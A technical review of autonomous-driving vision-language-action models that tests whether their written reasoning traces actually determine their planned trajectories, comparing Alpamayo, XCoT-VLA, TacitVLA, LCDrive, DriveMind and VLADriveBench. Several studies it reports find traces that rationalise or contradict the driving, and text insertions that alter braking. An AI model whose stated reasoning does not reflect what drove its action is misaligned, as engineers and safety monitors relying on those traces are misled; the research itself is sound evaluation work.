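The improvements in reasoning grade and consistency call for some caution, because RL trained the model to score well on these same measures. Even with all three rewards, about one trace in six either did not match the trajectory or stated no decision the software could identify. *Alpamayo-R1* gives no margins of error for these figures.

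The ADE figures also show that minADE6 can be much lower than the error of a model's most likely plan. The SFT model's most likely plan was off by 2.12 metres, whereas models of the same size had minADE6 values below 1 metre in the tests above.

### The released models

NVIDIA has since released three models, and the first, unlike the later two, lacks the RL training that raised consistency in the paper. NVIDIA published this model's weights in December 2025 and renamed it from Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 1 the next month. According to dedarrow, a developer writing on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, NVIDIA confirms in its FAQ that these weights had SFT but no RL.

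One user, dedarrow, reported that Alpamayo 1's explanations often contradicted its trajectories in tests. In one case, the text said to nudge left past a parked car, but the trajectory curved right and the simulated vehicle crashed. The report gives no failure rate, but the consistency reward is meant to reduce this kind of contradiction.

| Model | Weights released | Parameters | RL | minADE6, hard samples | AlpaSim score |
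|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | December 2025 | 10 billion | No | 1.22 m | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | 10 billion | Yes | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | 34 billion | Yes | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The AlpaSim score almost doubled from Alpamayo 1 to Alpamayo 1.5. RL may explain much of this, but NVIDIA also switched to a newer backbone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times as large as Alpamayo 1.5, but its minADE6 is only five millimetres lower, and the difference in AlpaSim score is within the margin of error.

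The test sets may also differ. NVIDIA's information card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), reports the model's minADE6 on 937 samples, while the figure for Alpamayo 2 Super comes from 1,434 samples.

Alpamayo 1 also receives less video than its labellers had. Its input is 0.4 seconds of video from four cameras and 1.6 seconds of the car's motion, but labellers can cite anything in the two seconds before the decision in a CoC label. If a pedestrian stepped behind a parked van one second before the decision, a labeller could still name them as the cause, although they would not appear in the model's video.

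None of the later releases shows whether the reasoning text improves driving. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) does not compare driving with and without reasoning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* repeats the original paper's results, followed by a leftover editorial note, "TODO: update the number when have 10B model." The improvements of 45% in reasoning and 37% in consistency come from the half-billion-parameter model, which has not been released.

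Both later models had RL before release, as NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* confirms for Alpamayo 2 Super. Outside developers can also run their own RL. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the model's code page, lists RL scripts released in April 2026, and another NVIDIA tool, AlpaGym, trains Alpamayo 1.5 while it drives in simulation. For a first attempt with AlpaGym, NVIDIA suggests rewarding progress and penalising serious safety failures. This reward doesn't score the text. In the paper, rewarding only the explanation let the trajectory drift away from it, and rewarding only the driving could likewise let the explanation drift away from the trajectory.

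NVIDIA promotes the traces as evidence that safety engineers could use to diagnose whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or action. This works only if the traces are faithful, which the consistency score does not measure.

The published models are too large to run in a car. NVIDIA intends them to be used to train smaller models, a process called distillation. NVIDIA says the smaller model can learn from the larger model's outputs or internal features. In August 2026, the company expected the first production cars with distilled versions around the end of the year or in early 2027.

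## Explanations used in training but not written while driving

Alpamayo-R1's results do not separate the benefit of training on explanations from the benefit of writing them while driving. Other teams have trained models on explanations, then shortened the text, replaced it with numbers or left it out when the model drives. If such a model drives as well as one that writes full sentences, the gain did not depend on writing full sentences while driving.

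### Short codes in XCoT-VLA

The Chinese carmaker XPeng uses ordinary sentences only to prepare its training labels. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), by XPeng's Foundation Model Team, describes a model that outputs two to six codes from a fixed list before it plans a trajectory. Each code is a single token with a set meaning, such as "decelerate" or "hold for red light".

Suppose a recorded car slows for a pedestrian while preparing to turn right. Software first identifies the manoeuvre from the car's path between three seconds before the labelled moment and six seconds after it. Several vision-language models then receive the scene and the manoeuvre, and each writes an explanation. The software sorts these explanations into standard categories and keeps the most common reason. If three models name the pedestrian and one names a parked van, it keeps the pedestrian. Fixed rules then turn the manoeuvre and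 the reason into codes, with the main manoeuvre first: "prepare right turn", "decelerate", "yield to hazard".

Agreement between the models removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes they share. All the models are also given what the car did, as GPT-5 is when it writes CoC labels. The codes lose detail, since "yield to hazard" doesn't specify that the hazard was a pedestrian, but some keep part of the reason. For example, there are separate codes for changing lanes to follow the route and to make better progress.

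XPeng trained the model on 3.6 million examples, 200,000 of them labelled by people, and compared it with three alternatives. The table gives the average error in metres over six seconds, measured separately along the road and across it.

| Training | General driving, along | General driving, across | Lane changes, along | Lane changes, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 1.645 | 0.261 | 1.822 | 0.594 |
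| Long explanations | 1.438 | 0.280 | 1.622 | 0.359 |
| Compact tokens without paired reasons and manoeuvres | 1.374 | 0.251 | 1.545 | 0.335 |
| XCoT codes | 1.323 | 0.216 | 1.455 | 0.309 |

The XCoT codes did best on every measure, but in lane changes, long explanations achieved more than four fifths of the codes' reduction in lateral error. The comparison between the codes and the compact tokens comes closest to testing whether the reasons matter. Lateral error was 14% lower with the codes than with the compact tokens in general driving, and 8% lower in lane changes. But the compact tokens lacked the meaning of the manoeuvre as well as the reason for it, so either could explain the difference.

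Two further tests make the size of the benefit uncertain. In one, XCoT codes reduced lateral error in lane changes by only 18%, or 24% with extra navigation data, compared with 48% in the table. XPeng warns against comparing this test with the one in the table because they use different sets of scenes. However, the trajectory-only model's scores on all four measures are identical to four decimal places in both tests, so XPeng may have reused the same scenes or copied the figures.

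The other test checked whether separate weights protect the planner. XPeng's network has one set of weights for processing the codes and another for processing the trajectory. When XPeng fine-tuned the model without this separation, the error along the road in the first two seconds rose from 0.28 to 1.17 metres. With separate weights it stayed at 0.28 metres, and the six-second error across the road fell from 0.230 to 0.187 metres. The six-second error along the road rose from 1.300 to 1.333 metres, whereas in the main comparison it fell by 20%. The codes seem to improve the car's choice of path more reliably than its choice of speed.

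The codes' advantage in speed is clearer. XPeng wants 12 new plans a second, which leaves 83.3 milliseconds for each. It estimates that six codes take 39 to 66 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre chip, depending on input length, while an 80-token explanation takes 279 to 307. Even a 40-token explanation would take about 149 milliseconds with the shortest input. These figures cover only the reasoning, and a car's own computer would be slower. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* puts one run of a text-generating model on typical in-car hardware at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds.

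All of XPeng's driving results are open-loop, and it has not yet tested the RL stage it proposes. Its model still writes something before it plans, so the results suggest that full sentences are unnecessary, but not that a model could do without any written reasoning.

### Text as a training target in VLM-AD

Some earlier models left the text out entirely. *VLM-AD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), developed at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write training labels for driving networks that contained no language model. GPT-4o received a front-camera image with the car's future path drawn on it in red. It described what the car was doing, what it would do next and why, and chose actions such as "stop" or "turn left" from fixed lists.

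A text encoder converted each description into 512 numbers. The driving network learned to predict these numbers from the same internal features it used for planning. When a description mentioned a red light, the network could predict the numbers well only if its features reflected the light or something that usually accompanied it. After training, the network drove without GPT-4o.

On the nuScenes recordings, this training reduced the UniAD network's average error from 1.03 to 0.88 metres and its collision rate from 0.31% to 0.19%. In a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, a different network completed an average of 84% of each long route, up from 75%, and its driving score rose from 30.3 to 35.3.

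The written reasons may not account for most of the gain in accuracy. The action labels alone reduced UniAD's error to 0.91 metres, while the descriptions alone reduced it to 0.89. Naming the manoeuvre also accounted for much of the improvement in EMMA and WorkDrive. The descriptions reduced the collision rate further, to 0.24%, compared with 0.29% for the action labels. But that gap is no larger than the one between UniAD's published collision rate and the 0.36% that Xu, Hu and colleagues measured when they reproduced its results.

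A more recent example is Orion-Lite, a 0.1-billion-parameter network that learned from a 7-billion-parameter driving model with a language component. According to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, Orion-Lite uses only vision and outperforms the larger model on the closed-loop Bench2Drive test.

These results show that using language only in training can improve driving. Neither small network can write explanations, so the results don't show whether writing them while driving would improve it further.

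### Hiding the text from the planner

Lu, You and colleagues at NVIDIA made this comparison in *TacitVLA* (October 2026). They trained three versions of a 3.9-billion-parameter model on 3.8 million driving events with CoC labels. Like Alpamayo-R1, the model has a backbone that can write a reasoning trace and an action expert that computes the trajectory.

The first of three versions trained without the explanations. The second learned to write them, and its action expert read the text before planning. The third, TacitVLA, trained on the same sequences as the second, but its action expert could not read the explanations, so they could affect its driving only by changing what the backbone learned about the scene. TacitVLA does not write explanations while driving.

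| | No explanations | Writes and reads explanations | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| minADE6 | 1.166 m | 1.140 m | 1.116 m |
| Scene score in simulation | 46.4 ± 2.2% | 52.3 ± 1.4% | 52.5 ± 0.3% |
| At-fault collisions | 6.9 ± 1.6% | 5.5 ± 0.5% | 6.7 ± 0.3% |
| Left the road | 9.5 ± 0.5% | 9.0 ± 0.1% | 10.0 ± 0.9% |
| Time per plan | 127 ms | 269 ms | 127 ms |

The simulation results come from 441 scenes in AlpaSim, each driven three times. Training on explanations raised the scene score by about six points whether or not the model wrote them while driving. TacitVLA also planned in less than half the time, saving 142 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with a robot arm in unfamiliar conditions. The arm succeeded in 67.6% of tests without explanations, 73.5% when the model wrote them and 72.9% when the model only trained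 on them.

The version that wrote explanations did better on collisions, driving 1.01 kilometres per at-fault collision or departure from the road, compared with 0.87 for each of the other two. TacitVLA's better scene score therefore did not come from fewer of these events. It must have improved on something else, since about 44% of its scenes ended in failure but at most 17% included one of these events. The ± figures show variation between repeated drives by the same model, not between training runs, so a second training run could change the ranking. Still, these results leave open the possibility that writing an explanation prevents some accidents.

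### Reasoning in latent tokens

A model can also keep the extra reasoning steps but replace the words with latent tokens, the numerical states described earlier. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) presents LCDrive, a model that reasons by trying out possible movements. LCDrive uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop after a given action.

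Suppose a car in the next lane may cut in. LCDrive proposes one second of its own movement, such as holding back, using ten action tokens, the same kind that make up its final trajectory. It then produces two latent tokens that summarise where nearby road users would be during that second, as seen from its own car. It repeats these steps until it has covered five seconds of movement, then works through a second possibility, such as moving forward. It plans its final trajectory with both possibilities available.

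In training, a version of LCDrive without reasoning proposes the car's movements. Software takes the positions of other road users from the recording and recalculates them as they would appear from the car's proposed position. Those road users move exactly as they did in the recording, so LCDrive can learn what the car would encounter along a different path, but not how other drivers would react. For example, if it proposes pulling out in front of a van, it learns to predict that the van will drive on as before.

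After this training, RL rewarded LCDrive for trajectories close to the human driver's. Tan and colleagues then tested the model on about 24,000 recorded clips. Their ADE is the average over six sampled trajectories, not the score of the best one.

| Reasoning | ADE | Left the road within 5 seconds | Collided within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.762 m | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| Text | 1.650 m | 3.0% | 0.9% |
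| Latent, before RL | 1.668 m | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Latent, after RL | 1.626 m | 3.3% | 0.8% |

Each model had an advantage in the comparison between LCDrive and text reasoning. The text model, which came from the Alpamayo-R1 team, had trained on more than 100 times as much driving data, which should have helped it. But only LCDrive was trained with RL, and the text model was ahead on all three measures until then. A text model might have gained as much from RL, since RL with the right rewards also made Alpamayo-R1's plans more accurate.

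The text model had a lower error than LCDrive in nine of 15 types of scenario, although Tan and colleagues write that LCDrive was better in all of them. The text model was better at following other vehicles, obeying traffic signals and responding to cars that cut in, where its error was half a metre lower. LCDrive was better at adjusting speed, passing stationary obstacles and general driving, which made up 30% of the clips. Its weakness with other vehicles is surprising because its latent tokens represent those vehicles, but inaccurate predictions may be the reason. When Tan and colleagues gave the model the true future positions, its error for cars cutting in fell from 2.385 to 1.220 metres.

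The standard version of LCDrive also produces 120 reasoning tokens, compared with an average of 72 for the text model. Versions with as few as 24 tokens still improved on a model without reasoning, but Tan and colleagues tested those only with the true positions supplied.

### Supervision, computation or sentences

These experiments make it unlikely that text improves driving mainly through the information its sentences give the planner. Lu and colleagues point out that a model writes its explanation from images and motion data the planner already has. The text can organise that information but cannot add to it.

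TacitVLA provides the best evidence that the benefit comes from training. Its planner used no text and no extra reasoning steps, but it matched the overall score of the version with both. LCDrive suggests that extra computation can also help without words if training gives it something useful to represent, as it did in LaST-VLA.

There is some evidence that writing out the reasoning while driving helps. In *AutoVLA-D*, written reasoning performed much better than pause tokens after RL, although the pause-token run may have gone badly.

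Even if the benefit comes from training, it may not come from the causal part of the labels, because TacitVLA learned the objects, the manoeuvres and the links between them together.

### What is lost without readable text

A model that plans without text doesn't explain why the car is about to act, but some designs are easier to interpret than others. XCoT-VLA's codes are still readable, and an engineer could draw LCDrive's proposed movements on a map. But Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their model's latent tokens can't easily be turned into something people can understand. OneVL, a latent model mentioned earlier, comes closer to combining planning without text and an explanation. According to *DriveFoundry*, its training requires the latent tokens to contain enough information to reconstruct an explanation, although the model does not write one while driving.

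The best argument for written explanations is that they let people check and correct a decision in the language they already use. Suppose a passenger says "stop after the bus shelter". A driving model can follow that instruction without writing anything, but if it first writes "stop before the bus shelter", the passenger can correct it before the car stops. Tang and colleagues note that people can also compare written reasoning with traffic rules. Software could make similar checks. If a model writes "proceed, the light is green" while a separate detector reports a red light, the car could brake before entering the junction.

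Text also makes a large collection of failures easier to search. An engineer with 1,000 cases of unnecessary braking could find every trace that mentions a pedestrian and check which videos contain one. If the model reasoned in latent tokens, the engineer would first need another network to translate them into text, and that translation could be wrong too.

Writing can also preserve information that is no longer visible. In one of Lu and colleagues' robot tests, the robot had to press a button a certain number of times. It succeeded in 7.7% of attempts without a written record of its steps and in about 74% with one. Their driving models discard the text after each plan, but a car could use such a record to remember a school sign it has already passed.

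For some of these purposes, a delay of 142 milliseconds may be acceptable, and XPeng's results suggest that the text could be much shorter. But a safety monitor or an engineer needs the text to reflect what determined the trajectory, and Tang and colleagues warn that a trace may only rationalise an action that a separate planner has already chosen. Lu and colleagues suggest that TacitVLA could write its explanation while the car carries out the plan. This would avoid the delay, but the action expert would have planned without the explanation as input. The text might correctly describe a pedestrian the backbone had detected, even if the pedestrian had no effect on the planned path.

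## Training with the reasoning removed in DriveMind

TacitVLA did not use explanations when planning, but it was still trained on them. A year earlier, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) trained driving models without explanations. It also withheld the camera images, the car's past movement and the route to test which inputs the planning depended on.

### How DriveMind separates the inputs

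For these experiments, Song and colleagues built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples covering 61 types of scenario from nuPlan's recordings of real driving. Common situations dominate such recordings, so they sampled each type in proportion to the square root of the number available. A type with 100 times as many recordings as another supplies only ten times as many samples. About a third of the dataset shows hard scenes, such as turns and busy crossings, and just over a quarter shows simple ones, such as waiting in traffic.

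A model trained on DriveMind receives simultaneous images from eight cameras and a block of text that Song and colleagues call the priors. The priors contain the car's position and velocity, both now and over the past three seconds, and a point on the next stretch of the route. The model writes a reasoning trace, then the car's position and velocity every 0.2 seconds for the next three seconds. Because the dataset stores these parts separately, researchers can remove any of them and retrain the model.

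GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning traces. It received the images, the path the expert driver later took, and nuPlan's records of lanes, traffic lights and nearby objects. It was prompted to explain the driving decision in predictive language, without mentioning the future data. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 samples and rejected two.

The low rejection rate does not show that the traces give the driver's real reasons, because a good rationalisation would also pass review. Reviewers checked whether a trace described the scene correctly, was logical and agreed with the driver's path. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the same labelling model explain 100 scenes with and without seeing the path. Human raters found severe hallucinations in 50% of the explanations written with the path and 29%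 of those written without it. In one explanation, the model invented a mandatory-turn sign. GPT-4.1 had nuPlan's list of real objects, which should have prevented some such inventions, but it could still have chosen the wrong object as the cause.

### Results with each input removed

Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different versions of the dataset. They tested each fine-tuned model on 200 scenarios from each of 14 types. nuPlan's open-loop score, out of 100, depends on how closely the plan matches the recorded path and direction. Its closed-loop score combines safety, progress, speed and comfort, and a serious failure such as leaving the road reduces it to zero. The table gives results for three seconds.

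| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE (metres) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 | 2.15% |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 | 2.55% |
| Priors only, no images or reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 | 2.45% |
| Reasoning, but no past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 | 5.09% |
| Reasoning, but no past or current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 | 5.27% |
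| Reasoning and images, but no priors | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 | 6.58% |
| All inputs, with reasoning, then GRPO | 92.25 | 91.74 | 0.36 | 2.45% |

Removing the reasoning made almost no difference. A model given only text about its own motion and route, with no view of the road, scored slightly higher than the full model on both measures. The full model had the fewest collisions, but its lead over the blind model was about eight of the 2,800 scenarios and could be due to chance. The blind model also matched the full one in hard scenes, with open-loop scores of 91.53 and 91.31.

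The pattern was the same with another base model, LLaVA-1.6, and with OmniDrive, a driving model that learns reasoning as separate tasks. It also held when Song and colleagues trained a model first to write explanations and then to plan from its own explanations.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) found something similar on nuScenes recordings in *Drive-R1*. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict trajectories without reasoning. When they tested it without the images, its average error fell from 0.59 to 0.56 metres.

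Removing the priors caused a large drop. Part of it was unavoidable, because images from a single moment cannot show how fast the car is moving. A model that isn't given the car's speed has to guess how far it will travel. The drop was much smaller in closed loop, where the model without priors still scored 79.19, compared with 36.99 for Qwen before any training on driving.

Song and colleagues did not train a model on images alone, with neither priors nor reasoning. If a model trained on images and reasoning, still without priors, had outperformed it, that would have suggested that the text helps when the car's own motion is not available as a shortcut.

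### Why recent motion predicts the near future

Suppose a car travels at a constant 10 metres per second. It was 20 metres back two seconds ago and 10 metres back one second ago. A model can continue the series and predict that the car will be 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. If the driver keeps this speed, the prediction is perfect, regardless of what is on the road.

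If the driver instead starts to brake gently for a pedestrian, at 1 m/s², the car travels 9.5, 18 and 25.5 metres after one, two and three seconds, and the prediction ends up 4.5 metres off. nuPlan's open-loop test counts a three-second plan as a miss only if it is more than six metres off, so a model given no image of the pedestrian would still pass. If the driver had begun to brake a second earlier, the car's history would already show the falling speed, and the model could continue the slowdown without an image of the pedestrian. The images matter most in the short interval after a reason to brake appears and before the car responds.

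Researchers had already found this ego-history shortcut in planners that wrote no explanations. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) introduced AD-MLP, a small network with no camera input. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used cameras, although those planners had fewer collisions. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues calculated that the car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. Continuing straight at the current speed gave an average error of 0.83 metres. A network given only the car's current motion and a driving command had an average error of 0.35 metres, close to the 0.37 metres of VAD, a camera-based planner. Giving VAD blank images made its plans only slightly worse, but changing the speed it was given altered them drastically.

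Longer closed-loop tests expose the shortcut. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran 15-second simulations on nuPlan and compared a simple rule-based planner with a network that received only the car's current motion. The network scored higher than the planner in open loop (69 to 38) but lower in closed loop (50 to 76). Adding the car's past motion raised the network's open-loop score to 72 and cut its closed-loop score to 34. This fits de Haan and colleagues' finding that a model with causal confusion can drive worse when it gets more information. AD-MLP had a success rate of only 1% in *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation.

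Song and colleagues' blind model scored 92.54 in closed loop, much higher than these results would suggest. Their closed-loop scores are for horizons of one to three seconds. If the simulated drives were that short, the blind model's errors had little time to accumulate, and the full model had little time to benefit from seeing or reasoning about the road. A longer test might have shown a clearer difference between the two models.

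### The Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis

Based on these results, Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. They describe the reasoning that models learn in training as "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan. Under this hypothesis, the scene and the priors produce the text, but the trajectory comes from the priors without depending on the text.

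Comparing separately trained models cannot establish that a model ignores the explanations it writes. A model trained with explanations might use them to plan, while another learns to plan equally well without them. The ablations show only that explanations were unnecessary for a high score on this test.

Song and colleagues therefore also changed the inputs of the fully trained model. When they replaced its images with a contradictory scene, its open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.36. This is stronger evidence that the model ignored its images than the success of a different model trained without images.

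Song and colleagues also replaced the driving decision in the model's trace with an incompatible one from another scenario, then let the model go on to generate the trajectory. The open-loop score fell only to 92.39 and the closed-loop score to 92.17. This result directly supports the hypothesis, but the intervention left the rest of the trace in place. They also report average scores rather than how far each trajectory moved, and a lenient score could hide small changes or a few large ones. Later studies of released models measured how far the trajectories moved.

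### What attention can show

Song and colleagues also calculated the share of the model's attention that the images, the priors and the reasoning trace each received while the model generated the trajectory. They measured this at three depths in the network.

| Share of attention while writing the trajectory | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.47% | 2.51% | 1.82% |
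| Priors | 11.52% | 17.93% | 26.97% |
| Reasoning trace | 17.11% | 21.12% | 19.37% |

The rest went to other text. While the model was writing its explanation, the images' share rose to 11.52% in the final layer, so the model seems to have used the images more for the explanation than for the plan.

In the table, the trace received about a fifth of the attention, and more than the priors did in the early and middle layers. Song and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and planning are "almost entirely disconnected" is therefore stronger than the table supports.

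Attention weights are weak evidence of cause. A large weight may have no effect on the output, as Kim and Canny found when they blacked out areas that their steering network had attended to. A small weight on the images can also be misleading, because a trajectory that attends to the trace may get image information through it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even high attention to the trace would indicate only a correlation.

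### Changing the car's stated motion

Their other diagnostic method, which they call a causal probe, changes the priors slightly and measures how far the planned endpoint moves. It needs no further training. In one version, they add a small sideways velocity to the car's stated motion, equal to a fraction δ of its speed v. They compare the movement of the endpoint with the distance that this extra velocity would carry the car over the planning time T:

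relative effect = distance the endpoint moves / (δ × v × T)

For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, δ = 0.1 adds a sideways velocity of one metre per second, which would carry the car three metres sideways over three seconds. The relative effect is 1 if the planned endpoint moves three metres and 0 if it doesn't move.

Song and colleagues used 300 scenarios to test the model trained with reasoning and GRPO. At δ = 0.1, its endpoint moved 5.89 metres on average, a relative effect of 2.17, which means the model exaggerated the false velocity. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model that they did not train for driving, had a relative effect of 1.35.

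Another version of the probe reversed the sideways part of the car's past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also changed direction, but in every case inspected, the trace still gave the correct reasons for the original manoeuvre.

The probe is better evidence of cause than attention because it changes an input and measures the result. It shows that the trajectory depends heavily on the stated motion. But a planner needs to know how the car is moving, so some sensitivity is correct. Song and colleagues argue that a robust model would detect from the images that the velocity is false, but that would be difficult with images from only one moment. The exaggerated response is a fault in any case, but a response of about 1 might only mean that the model relied on the stated velocity.

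The size of the response also can't show whether the explanation matters, since a model could depend on both its motion history and its text. The contradictions between text and trajectory are more informative, because in those cases the trajectory followed the motion history instead of the explanation.

### Testing the hypothesis beyond DriveMind

Song and colleagues argue that the disconnect is fundamental to current training methods, and that reinforcement learning fails to repair it. But their main GRPO reward mostly scored the accuracy of positions and velocities, with a small part for correct format. They later added a reward for mentioning the important objects in the scene. The model learned to mention most of them, but its endpoint still moved 5.77 metres under the probe. Unlike Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward, neither reward checked whether the trajectory matched the text. The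 experiments show that better descriptions don't automatically affect the plan, but they don't rule out a reward that connects the two.

The output format may also encourage the shortcut. These models write coordinates as text, in the same format as the past positions in their input, so continuing the series of numbers can be easier than working out a path from images. *Vega* (2026) notes that models that write waypoints as text struggle because language models are poor at precise numerical reasoning. Many newer driving models compute the trajectory in a separate component, though they still receive the car's recent motion as input.

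Other designs can depend less on that motion. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) presents AdaptiveAD, a planner without a language model. Its driving scores on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive stayed higher than a comparison model's when its motion data was disturbed.

Song and colleagues also fine-tuned small models and left larger ones to future work. A small model may learn little from long explanations, particularly if they are flawed. In *Drive-R1*, training only on long traces raised the average error from 0.45 to 0.56 metres. Training on a mixture of short traces for simple scenes and long ones for complex scenes reduced it to 0.41, and reinforcement learning reduced it further to 0.37.

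A driving model can do well without training on reasoning traces. *NoRD* (2026) describes a VLA trained without them that ranked third among VLAs on Waymo's WOD-E2E, which tests difficult scenes where continuing the car's recent motion should be less effective.

In Alpamayo-R1, by contrast, training with reasoning made plans more accurate, even though every version received the car's recent motion as input. One reason may be that NVIDIA labeled moments just before the car changes its movement, when its past motion is least useful for predicting what the driver will do next.

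## Replacing the reasoning text in simulated drives (VLADriveBench)

Song and colleagues replaced only the driving decision in their model's trace and reported the effect as a change in average score. In *VLADriveBench* (June 2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs replaced the whole trace in models that other teams had released, and measured how far the planned path moved. One model's text usually matched its driving, but the meaning of the text had no sensible effect on the path. Another model's text matched its driving less often, yet changing the text could make the car brake on an empty road or hit a pedestrian.

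### The models and the scenes

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION, built by Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi, and two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo R1 (since renamed Alpamayo 1) and Alpamayo 1.5.

ORION (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes three answers before it plans, which describe the scene, list important objects with their positions, and state what the car should do and why. The model is designed to gather the images and all three answers into a single planning token, and the planner computes the trajectory from that token alone. *ORION* presents drives in which the path follows the stated decision as evidence that the model is interpretable. Alpamayo writes one sentence, and its action expert reads the stored states of the images and the sentence together.

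All the drives took place in the CARLA simulator, which also produced ORION's training data. Alpamayo was trained on real roads, so CARLA's images are unlike its training data. Each scene had clear weather, no other traffic and one thing that might require a response: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Some scenes required no response, such as those with a stopped car in the next lane. For most of the text replacements, Nguyen and colleagues used two empty roads, one urban and one suburban, where the images give no reason to brake.

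### How often the text agreed with the driving

Before changing any reasoning text, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often it agreed with the car's change of speed. They had three language models label the action stated in each trace and used the majority label. These labels almost always matched a person's on a sample of 200 traces.

The measure is lenient because driving language is ambiguous. "Maintain speed" means holding steady when the car is moving at 8 metres per second, but it means speeding up when the car has just stopped. Each text and each action could therefore have more than one of the labels "accelerate", "maintain" and "decelerate", and they agreed if they shared at least one. The table gives the agreement when the car was 10 to 20 metres from the object.

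| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 82% | 100% | 99% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 94% | 59% | 56% |
| Stopped car in the lane | 92% | 64% | 13% |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 100% | 50% | 82% |
| Red light | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Green light | 84% | 86% | 55% |
| Stop sign | 74% | 92% | 100% |

Averaging the published rates over all scenes and distances gives about 89% for ORION, 78% for R1 and 77% for Alpamayo 1.5. But both Alpamayo models did better than ORION with pedestrians standing or walking in the lane, and Alpamayo 1.5 also did better with stop signs.

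Timing explains some of Alpamayo's low figures. It brakes early and is crawling well before it reaches the obstacle, while its text still calls for slowing down. At speeds between 2 and 4 metres per second, the two Alpamayo models' actions counted as "maintain" in all but one of 4,542 measurements, regardless of the text.

The scoring rule may have contributed to this. A change of less than 10% in the target speed can count as "maintain", which at 3 m/s is a change of less than 0.3 m/s. If the target applies to the next tenth of a second, only braking harder than 3 m/s² would clearly count as slowing down. ORION and Alpamayo also used different software to turn a planned path into motion, which makes their agreement rates harder to compare.

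ORION's text was often wrong about the scene. When a pedestrian was in its lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, the text mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time, and it included something that wasn't there 60% of the time. Within 10 metres of a red light, the colour was correct in only 54% of the traces that mentioned the light. About 14% of the traces in a checked sample were self-contradictory, compared with less than 0.2% for Alpamayo. Yet ORION had scored 77.74 on the closed-loop Bench2Drive test, well ahead of earlier models. If its path depended on its text, such unreliable text should have made it drive badly.

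### How to replace a model's text

Suppose Alpamayo 1.5 is on an empty road and has written that it will keep its lane. Before the model plans its path, VLADriveBench replaces this sentence with "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane." It runs the new words through the network one at a time, so the stored states are the same as if the model had generated the sentence itself. The action expert then plans with the same images, record of the car's motion and random numbers as with the original sentence, so any change in the path must come from the inserted sentence. For ORION, VLADriveBench replaces the three answers before the model computes its planning token.

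The replacement procedure could itself affect the model, for instance by splitting the words into different tokens. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues removed each model's own text and put it back by the same procedure. Alpamayo's path did not change, and ORION's endpoint moved by less than two millimetres, probably because of rounding in the graphics processor.

This control shows that the procedure works, but not that a model responds to the meaning of the inserted text. The model might respond to the text's length or to one unusual word. To test this, researchers have to compare several texts and check whether each moves the path in the direction its meaning implies.

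Nguyen and colleagues made this comparison in two ways. In open loop, they measured how each text changed the planned distance at a single step, without letting the changed plan affect the drive. In closed loop, they inserted the text at every step and let the car follow the resulting plans.

### ORION's response to nonsense

Texts that called for braking made ORION plan to travel further. The table gives the change in planned distance after three seconds, averaged over nine runs on the urban road, and the car's average closed-loop speed over three runs.

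| Inserted text | Change in planned distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text, put back | 0.00 m | 6.45 m/s |
| Pedestrian blocking the lane, stop | +0.19 m | 8.17 m/s |
| Red light ahead, stop | +0.22 m | 8.18 m/s |
| No immediate obstacles, accelerate | +0.17 m | 6.35 m/s |
| Text from a moment when ORION braked | −0.43 m | 5.43 m/s |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m | 5.41 m/s |
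| "depicts" repeated to the same length | −0.82 m | – |
| "depicts" 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m | 3.53 m/s |

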